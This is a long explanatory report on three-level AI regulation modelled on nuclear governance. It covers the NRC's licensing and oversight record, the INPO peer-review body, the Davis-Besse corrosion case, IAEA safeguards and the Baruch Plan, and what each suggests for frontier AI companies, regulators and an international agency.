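# Regulating AI at three levels: companies, national regulators and an international agency on the nuclear model

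## The three levels and the nuclear institutions they copy

Three-level regulation of AI is a proposal to control the most capable AI systems inside the companies that build them, through a regulator in each country, and through an international body. Its supporters usually model it on civil nuclear power. The company that owns a nuclear plant is responsible for its safety. A national agency, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licenses and inspects the plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

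*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model for an international AI body, and some discuss the NRC as a possible model for a domestic regulator.

Regulating AI involves four tasks, whatever the model: setting the rules, checking that companies follow them, stopping activities that have become too dangerous, and responding when accidents happen anyway. Much of the argument about the three levels is about who should get which task.

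### The 2023 statement

The usual form of the proposal comes from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short text that three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published on 22 May 2023. It is about future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). The founders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

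The founders expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deploy a system and how securely they must keep it. The founders had some hope that this would be practical because computing power and energy use could be tracked.

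They also proposed that companies start by voluntarily adopting elements of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries would then implement those elements, and the international authority would come last.

The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its whole future, and would leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits. Separately, the founders wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing a limit on how fast capability grows each year. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman put a similar idea to other labs in November 2026.

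This order is attractive because nobody has to wait for a treaty. But each step stays optional until somebody takes the next one, and the founders did not explain what should happen if a company or country declined. Nuclear history offers little guidance because nuclear governance developed in a different order. The IAEA was 37 years old when states adopted the first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear plants in 1994.

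### How the nuclear levels connect

The operator is the company that runs the dangerous activity, such as a plant owner in the nuclear case or an AI developer in the proposals. Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the operator of a nuclear plant holds the prime responsibility for safety throughout the plant's life and cannot delegate it. It must train its staff, verify the design and equipment, and keep control of radioactive material and waste. The operator is responsible even if it never obtained permission to run the plant.

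The national regulator, one level above the operator, is a government body that can set binding rules for companies in its territory, inspect them and penalise them. Its strongest instrument is the licence, which a company must hold before it starts and which the regulator can withdraw. Under the IAEA principles, a company must show the regulator that its safety measures are adequate before it builds or starts up a plant, and again later as equipment ages or standards change. The regulator therefore needs its own legal authority, money and technical skill, and it must be independent of the companies it oversees.

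Article 7 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, whose text appears in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), requires each member state to establish national safety requirements and a licensing system for nuclear installations.

The IAEA does not license reactors and cannot order one to close. It publishes more than 200 safety standards, but these bind only the agency itself and states in relation to operations that the agency assists. Otherwise, states choose whether to adopt them. Colgan, Delattre and Pinak, in *IAEA Safety Standards*, quote the agency's statute, under which it applies the standards to a country's own nuclear activities only "at the request of a State". The UK's nuclear regulator, the ONR, also says in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that the standards "are not binding on states".

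Even so, many countries have written them into national regulations, and the British regulator used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own safety principles. Members of the 1994 convention also report to each other every three years on how they meet their obligations and question one another's reports. This process relies on peer pressure, however, and the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) states that ultimate responsibility for nuclear safety within a state "rests entirely with that State".

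### Safeguards and nuclear safety

The IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants, which is probably the source of much of the confusion about its role. The inspectors are there for safeguards, which are checks that a state has not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. National regulators enforce nuclear safety, the prevention of accidents at plants, and the IAEA only advises on it. A plant could therefore pass a safeguards inspection even if its cooling pumps were about to fail.

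Safeguards start from what a state declares. Each year, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, the agency gathers information about a state and compares it with the state's declarations, designs an approach for that state, carries out checks in the field and at headquarters, and then concludes whether the state is keeping its commitments. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept such checks on all their peaceful nuclear material. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

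The IAEA cannot punish states. If it finds a violation, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, but Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that enforcement then depends on governments. Yet Wasil observes that proposals for an "IAEA for AI" generally describe a body responsible for ensuring that AI development is safe and for setting and monitoring safety standards. The authority in OpenAI's 2023 statement would also restrict deployment. Its nuclear equivalent would be an international version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does not exist.

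The idea remains possible, since governments could give a new agency powers that the IAEA lacks. But this would be a new kind of institution, and the IAEA's long survival is weak evidence that governments would agree to it. OpenAI's position has since shifted. In February 2026, Altman was again calling for "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The global standards that the company proposed that September would leave adoption to national governments (Constantin, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, 2026), which is much closer to how IAEA safety standards work. Another possibility is jurisdictional certification, in which an international body checks whether a country's regulation meets a standard but does not inspect companies itself.

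An older objection concerns only safeguards. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argued that nuclear inspection succeeds because weapons need rare materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software. If they are right, an AI agency would struggle even with the job the IAEA does well. Supporters of the model reply that advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could track.

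Accidents are the only part of nuclear safety where states owe each other specific duties. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they adopted two conventions. The first applies when a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. It requires a state to notify, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that the accident may physically affect, and to give the accident's nature, time and exact location. Under the second, a state asked for help must promptly decide whether it can give any, but it may refuse. Within each country, the operator, the regulator and other parts of government must have emergency plans ready in advance.

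| Task | Operator | National regulator | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Writes plant procedures within national rules | Sets binding requirements | Publishes standards that states may adopt |
| Checking compliance | Verifies its own design, equipment and staff | Assesses and inspects plants | Verifies states' declarations about nuclear material; reviews safety when a state asks |
| Stopping an activity | Can shut down its own plant | Can refuse or withdraw a licence | Cannot close a plant; can report a safeguards violation to the Security Council |
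| Responding to an accident | Acts at the scene under a prepared plan | Prepares with the rest of government | Passes on warnings and requests for help |

### The AI terms

An AI regulator would license something harder to define than a reactor. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability alone and adds that the boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a model. On that view, a model could come within the regulator's scope after its release, without further training, because somebody connected it to new tools.

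Lawmakers have often preferred measurable criteria such as compute thresholds, which apply extra rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that under the EU AI Act, regulators presume a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The former US Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for reporting to the government ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Compute is convenient for regulators because developers can estimate it before training begins. However, it is only a proxy for risk, and a more efficient method can produce a dangerous model below the threshold.

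At the company level, the main instrument is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its core as "if-then commitments". If tests show, for example, that a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, then the company tightens security or holds back the release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined twelve published policies in 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold.

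Pre-release testing means that somebody outside the company examines a model before customers get it. In several countries, a government body called an AI security institute (or AI safety institute) does this work. It usually has no power to block a model, so its approval is not a licence. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, proposes separating testing from licensing in the United States. A federal testing centre would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). OpenAI also wants federal law to override state law, which is called preemption, where states regulate the same risks.

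Testing before release can still come too late, because internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company with or without a public release, may begin well before any customer sees the model. A reactor operator needs the regulator's agreement before start-up, whereas AI companies have largely run their own checks at this stage. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes a compulsory evaluation that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model before wider internal use. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks.

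### Kinds of evidence

The nuclear industry provides the longest available record of how operators, national regulators and an international agency work alongside each other. This record can show how such institutions behave when industry or governments resist them, but not that AI would go the same way. Hatz notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that researchers often generalise from a single case. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because researchers can learn even from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI.

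Analysts can study institutional design to identify a task that nobody is responsible for, or a power that no government has agreed to give up, but they cannot use it to predict whether governments will agree. Technical feasibility studies cover only what an inspector could detect with a given method and degree of access, and a successful trial does not guarantee that a government will let the inspector in.

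Observing the AI rules now in operation shows who has which duties and whether companies carry them out. Most of these rules are too new for anyone to say whether they prevent accidents, and their effects are hard to separate from other circumstances. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements and warned that so few cases can reveal patterns but not causes. Rost included voluntary company commitments because, in Rost's judgement, they actually govern the most capable systems. Case reports follow one incident closely enough to show where a warning stalled or who actually had the power to stop something. They are a poor guide to how often such things happen, since the incidents that reach the public are seldom typical.

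## The record of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and plant operators

### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The first nuclear safety regulator in the United States was also the industry's chief promoter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to encourage companies to build nuclear plants and make sure the plants were safe. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC wanted enough regulation to protect the public but not so much that it inhibited the industry's growth, which was difficult to achieve in a new industry.

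The AEC first tried to separate regulation from development internally, putting them under separate managers in 1961 and moving them to separate sites in 1963. But the same commissioners still oversaw both, and in the early 1970s long public hearings on emergency cooling revealed that some of the government's own experts doubted the AEC's safety rules. In 1973 the AEC asked Congress for a legal separation, and President Gerald Ford signed it into law on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The law gave licensing and regulation to the new NRC, under five commissioners, and development work to another agency.

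The split removed the formal conflict of interest, but much of the NRC's staff came straight from the AEC and brought its rules and habits with them. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident showed how much of the old approach had survived.

### Licences, inspectors and fees

For decades, a company that wanted to run a reactor had to apply for a construction permit with a preliminary safety analysis, and then for an operating licence when the plant was nearly complete. This let companies start building before they had finished the design, but the NRC could then demand changes to a half-built plant. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a combined licence instead, which settles most design questions before construction. NRC staff check the finished plant against criteria in the licence, and the company cannot run the plant until it meets them. An initial operating licence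 lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20 years at a time.

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating power plant. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a staff paper for the commissioners, King (2026) values them because they see the plant daily, respond quickly to events and can spot problems early. Specialists from regional offices also visit. At the start of 2026, the standard inspection programme took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, or about one full-time employee's working year.

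The nuclear industry pays for most of the NRC's work. Companies pay by the hour when its staff review their applications, and licence holders also pay an annual fee. Congress still sets the agency's budget, and the fees reimburse the Treasury.

The NRC has also handed part of its work to state governments. Kock's *NRC & Agreement States* traces the programme to a 1959 law. These "Agreement States" license, inspect and penalise users of radioactive material in hospitals, universities and industry. The NRC still regulates all power reactors, research reactors and fuel-cycle facilities, even in those states, according to its *Backgrounder on Agreement States*. Indiana became the 41st Agreement State in September 2026 and took over about 213 licences, Newsroom America reported.

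Before signing an agreement with a state, the NRC must find that the state's programme adequately protects public health and is compatible with its own. It reviews the programme afterwards and can take the authority back. This is probably the closest working parallel to jurisdictional certification, since the higher body checks the regulator and leaves the regulator to oversee the companies. But the NRC held the authority first, and an international AI body could take over a national regulator's authority only if governments gave it that power.

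### How the NRC rates a plant

Until 2000, the NRC graded each reactor about once every two years. King writes that the grading system was widely seen as inconsistent and "highly subjective". Bad grades could put a reactor on a watch list but had few other consequences. For example, the Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years, according to *Reactor Oversight Process* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC.

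The replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, begins with performance indicators that each plant's operator reports every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, failures of safety systems, leaks of reactor coolant and results of emergency drills. The indicators fall under seven "cornerstones", which range from preventing the events that start accidents to physical security. Each indicator has a colour. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' example, a reactor's fourth unplanned shutdown moved its indicator from green to white, an early warning that performance has slipped but risk has not yet risen much.

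Inspectors check whether the operator's figures are accurate and look at what the figures do not cover. When they find a problem, they first ask whether the company did something wrong. If a pump breaks because of a poor maintenance procedure, the finding under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) is the procedure, not the broken pump. If nobody was at fault, the NRC deals with the breakdown outside this process. Where the company was at fault, inspectors screen out minor failures and estimate how much the rest increased the risk of reactor core damage.

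| Colour | Added frequency of core damage | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 per year | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000 and up to 1 in 100,000 per year | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000 and up to 1 in 10,000 per year | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 per year | High |

The calculation subtracts the plant's normal core-damage frequency from the estimated frequency with the fault, then multiplies the difference by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted. Suppose a plant normally has an estimated core-damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, and a failed pump raises this to 20 in 100,000. If the pump is out for a day, the added risk is about 0.5 in a million, which is green. If it is out for a week, the finding is white, and for a month, yellow. A second scale, ten times stricter, covers accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material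 early. Some findings, such as those on security, depend more on fixed criteria or judgement.

An inspector can usually settle a green finding. A finding that may be more serious goes to a panel of managers and risk analysts, and the NRC aims to reach a final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem.

Each quarter, the NRC combines the colours of a reactor's indicators and findings to place it in one of five columns, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. An all-green reactor receives only the standard inspections. As other colours accumulate, the reactor moves to the right and the NRC responds with more inspections, meetings with senior managers, formal orders and, in the worst case, suspension of the licence. The public can see most of the ratings, but the NRC withholds the details on security.

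According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, fines under the old system often arrived long after the violation and cost the company far less than the repairs. The NRC now mostly reserves fines for serious cases, such as when a company punishes workers who raise safety concerns or deliberately misreports information. These offences matter beyond their direct effect on a reactor because much of the system relies on what companies report about themselves.

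US power reactors have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation, according to POWER Magazine, with one core melt at a large commercial plant. That record is too short to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million, so analysts instead count failures of equipment that fails often enough to measure, such as pumps, valves and diesel generators. They map the combinations of failures that would damage the core and multiply the probabilities along each path, adjusting for human error and for failures that share a cause. The NRC maintains such a model for each plant.

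These models are good for ranking faults, since the same assumptions apply to each fault being compared. They are less reliable as absolute estimates and weakest on failures that nobody thought to include.

### How operators came to police one another

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation left the plant.

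A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer of both reactors wrote memos warning that the mistake could be much worse elsewhere, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, and it reported in October 1979. The Kemeny Commission blamed poor training and confusing procedures, and found that the NRC had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. The commission thought more rules would not be enough, because companies had come to treat compliance as safety. It told the industry to set its own standards of excellence and check that companies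 met them.

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every US company with a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. Many of its members are on loan from other plants, so a shift manager may have another shift manager watching the control room. The team discusses its findings with the company's top managers and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. (Operators worldwide created a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after Chernobyl.)

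The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports and ratings from the public but shows the chief executives how their plants compare. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought this comparison was central to its influence. An executive with a poor rating had to face colleagues who knew about it and had a reason to care. The "hostages" of Rees's title are the companies, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them.

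Insurance gives plant owners a financial stake in one another's safety. They insure their property largely through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Under federal liability law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute.

Peer pressure had limits even in Rees's largely favourable account. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the board, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the NRC, because a company that ignored its peers still had to fear a regulator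 that could close the plant.

Plant performance improved a great deal in INPO's first fifteen years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC was imposing new training and equipment requirements over the same period and operators were gaining experience. All the plants joined INPO at once, so there is no comparison group to isolate its effect.

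### Davis-Besse in 2002

Davis-Besse, the source of the missed warning in 1977, later had the most serious US safety problem since Three Mile Island. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. It leaked through a cracked nozzle in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, and over several years the acid ate through the lid. In March 2002, workers repairing the nozzle found a hole about the size of a football and more than six inches deep. Water at around 150 times atmospheric pressure was held back only by a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, which was not designed for that purpose.

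The company, FirstEnergy, had seen many signs of trouble. Its staff had found acid deposits on the lid during refuelling outages but restarted the reactor in 2000 without removing them all. From 1999, rust particles clogged the radiation monitors' filters so quickly that workers had to change the filters every day or two. Managers treated the clogging as a maintenance nuisance and did not trace the rust to its source.

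INPO's teams visited during the years when the hole was growing and failed to find it. They had the experience to understand what acid does to steel, but inspectors on a two-week visit rely heavily on what the plant's staff consider important. Because INPO's reports are confidential, outsiders also could not notice that its assessment of the plant was wrong.

The NRC's resident inspectors knew about the clogged filters and some of the acid deposits but did not see their significance either. After inspectors found dangerous cracks at a similar plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked operators in August 2001 to examine vulnerable nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its planned outage in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor, but the agency dropped it and agreed to a compromise date in mid-February.

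The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced that decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the risk estimate behind the decision was flawed and too low. Even that estimate exceeded the level of risk that the NRC normally accepted.

Before the discovery, Davis-Besse's public ratings were green. The NRC gave the corrosion a red finding in 2003, kept the plant closed until 2004 and later fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. The company paid another $28 million under a 2006 agreement with federal prosecutors, in which it accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

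The three checks failed together because they were less independent than they looked. INPO and the NRC both relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own plant, and all three organisations had become used to seeing acid deposits. A third or fourth reviewer with the same information would probably have added little. An early inspection of the lid would have exposed the problem, and the NRC had the power to order one.

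### Did the NRC stifle nuclear power?

Other critics think the NRC has been far too strict. President Donald Trump made this criticism in May 2025 in Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). According to the order, the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC, which he said tried to eliminate remote risks and ignored the consequences of doing without nuclear power, including pollution from other fuels.

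That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the NRC can only license reactors that companies apply to build. No company applied to build a new power reactor between the late 1970s and 2007. Orders had begun to collapse before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive.

The two completed reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, also point to other causes. The NRC took just under four years to approve them, from 2008 to 2012. Construction of the first then took about eleven years, and the project's cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. In South Carolina, the owners of the V.C. Summer plant received licences for two reactors of the same design but abandoned the reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Companies with licences for new reactors at Fermi in Michigan and Turkey Point in Florida have never built them.

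Critics can reply that licensing times leave out most of the burden. A company may never apply because it expects a long and costly review. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says preparing its first design application cost more than $500 million. Many of the plants under construction in 1979 also had to change their designs midway, which was expensive because interest was accumulating on their loans.

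The best evidence on costs supports part of this argument. In a 2020 study in *Joule*, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" factors, such as the supervision of workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in US plants' construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. Some of the extra supervision may itself come from NRC quality rules, so the study does not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management. But France's Flamanville 3 reactor, under a different regulator, took 17 years to build and cost about four times its original budget.

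Trump also accused the NRC of prolonging reviews to maximise its hourly fees. An applicant does pay more for a slow review, but the agency has little to gain, since higher fees do not raise its budget.

Regulation probably raised costs and discouraged some projects, especially in the decade after Three Mile Island. But it does not explain why companies that already had licences so often went over budget or did not build at all.

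### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress had already told the NRC to be quicker in the ADVANCE Act, a bipartisan law of 2024 that required it to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy. Trump's order went much further. The NRC must decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and its mission must include "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It must also weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, cut staff, and rewrite all its regulations by November 2026.

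This moves the NRC some way back towards the AEC's double role, but the NRC still does not develop or pay for reactors, so it has no projects of its own to protect.

The rewrite covers 47 regulations in 27 rulemakings, according to a September 2026 letter from Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, two senior Democrats in Congress (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed dose thresholds. Another is 553 pages long, and Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

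Most of this is not yet law. The NRC finalised its first major change to reactor regulations under the order in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants can now use test data from reactors sponsored by the Energy Department or the War Department, but they must still show that the commercial version meets NRC requirements. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the overhaul to continue "well into next year", past the president's deadline (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

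In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with earlier and planned ones, cut standard inspection hours by 38%. Plants keep their two resident inspectors, but regional teams visit less often, some inspections become remote, and the NRC will document fewer findings of very low significance, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. By 2028, operators will lead the mock attacks that test their own security while the NRC observes (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, Nuclear News, 2026).

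King justifies the cut by arguing that plants have become safer. Events that could have led towards core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, and findings and indicators worse than green have averaged about 70% lower since 2015 than before. King acknowledges that changes in how the NRC judges security findings account for part of that last drop. At least one staff member formally disagreed with the plan for screening minor issues.

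The figures are reasonable evidence that 2,012 hours was more than many plants needed. They don't show how many hours are enough, because the improvement happened while the NRC was inspecting at close to the full rate. The plan to document fewer minor findings may matter more than the hours. The early signs at Davis-Besse looked minor, and a pattern is harder to see when fewer such findings are on record.

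The NRC also lost about 500 staff on net between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, and it had barely used the new hiring and pay powers that Congress gave it. A rule announced in November 2026 limits its independent committee of reactor experts to new designs and significant safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). AI may make up for some of the lost labour. An NRC official said it was already shortening reviews (Graham's *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (2026)).

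People disagree about whether the NRC is still independent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's orders had compromised its independence, partly because the White House must now approve changes to regulations. Nieh rejected this and told Murphy that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions". The NRC's legal independence also depends on the Supreme Court's ruling on independent agencies. It is too early to judge from the accident record, because if weaker oversight lets equipment deteriorate, the damage may take years to appear, as it did under the lid at Davis-Besse.

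### What carries over to AI

Researchers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear regulation tend to be optimistic about national regulation. Hatz found that researchers writing on domestic safety rules generally expect AI regulators to build on proven frameworks. One of their proposals, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

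The NRC could set numerical limits because it had a stable technology to measure. Most US reactors belong to two design families, many have run for over 40 years, and everyone agrees that a melted core is the outcome to avoid. Unlike the NRC, an AI regulator would have no list of parts with known failure rates. Developers replace their models within months, and copies of one model have the same flaws, so many copies can fail at once. A frontier developer could produce a one-in-a-million estimate if a rule required it, but nobody could check the estimate against experience.

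Other parts of the system do not need such numbers. Resident inspectors, a response that escalates as problems accumulate, and heavy penalties for misleading the regulator or punishing whistleblowers could all work for AI companies. The experience at Davis-Besse suggests that inspectors should have their own access to systems and test results, because reviewers who see only the company's summaries tend to repeat its mistakes.

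A body like INPO looks harder to create for AI. When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies that lost no customers by teaching a neighbour how to run a plant better. Frontier developers compete directly, and sharing what they know about a model's weaknesses may also reveal how they built it. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, though it noted that oil companies also guard their technology from one another. But there are few frontier developers, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules on all of them, the kind of shared fate Rees described. Even then, the Peach Bottom case suggests that peers would need a regulator with the power to stop a company that ignored them.

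One core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years is also too little data to show whether the NRC, INPO, better equipment or luck prevented more. That uncertainty makes a safety regulator easy to attack after a long quiet period, when critics can point to the costs of regulation but the regulator cannot show which accidents it prevented. Kaptur and Murray asked the NRC what results would lead it to restore a requirement it had dropped. An AI regulator would face the same question sooner, because it would have to revise its rules far more often and with much less data.

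## The record of the International Atomic Energy Agency

### The Baruch Plan

No international body has ever had the NRC's power to order a reactor to shut down, although the United States proposed one in 1946. A committee of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspection alone would not keep nuclear energy peaceful. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and an inspector cannot know how its owner will use it in the future. The committee wanted an international authority to own or run the uranium mines and every plant that could produce bomb material, and to license safer activities. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so cheating would be easier to recognise.

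Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and then work out the controls. It also refused to give up its veto, and it was secretly building a bomb, which the new authority would have stopped. In December 1946 ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended the plan because it was pointless without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

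Historians still argue about whether Truman's government expected the offer to succeed. The dispute over whether controls or disarmament should come first could easily recur with AI. A country that is ahead will want working controls before it gives anything up, while a country that is behind will suspect that the controls are meant to keep it behind.

### A weaker agency with two jobs

The next American proposal was much more modest. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower suggested an agency that would collect nuclear material from the great powers and share it out for peaceful use. The shared stock remained small, but the IAEA began work in 1957. Its Statute required it to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help was not used for military purposes.

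The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use. A similar double role discredited the Atomic Energy Commission in the United States, but at the IAEA, promotion gave countries a reason to join. A country that accepted inspectors could get training, equipment and help with nuclear medicine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and suggested that an AI agreement could similarly attract members by sharing safe applications. However, help meant for peaceful use can end up contributing to weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

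At first, the IAEA could inspect only the plants and materials that a state had agreed to submit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, greatly expanded these checks. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear power, and the weapon states promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

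A 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. As Wasil and colleagues explain, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

### From the plant's books to the inspector

States without nuclear weapons carry out their treaty promise through a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It works like this:

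1. The state gives the agency the design of each nuclear plant. Together they divide the plant into areas where somebody can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays.
2. The operator measures its nuclear material, records every movement and takes a full physical inventory, usually once a year.
3. The state runs a national accounting system, which collects the operators' figures. In the European Union, the European Commission does this for all the member states.
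4. The state sends the agency an initial list of all its nuclear material, then reports on changes each month and a balance after each inventory.
5. Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. Cameras and seals help them detect movements between visits.
6. The agency evaluates the results and draws a conclusion about the state each year.

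Each of the three levels relies on information from the level below. States can report on their nuclear material only because operators measure it, and without those reports a few hundred inspectors would have to account for the world's nuclear material by themselves. An international AI agency would also need national governments that already collect reliable information from companies. This is a point in favour of OpenAI's 2023 proposal, which put the international authority last.

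A national regulator such as the NRC has to worry about dishonest companies, but the IAEA has to consider that a company and its government may be cheating together. Its inspectors therefore take their own measurements. Jurisdictional certification would lack that protection, because a body that never inspected companies would have trouble detecting a government that helped them break the rules.

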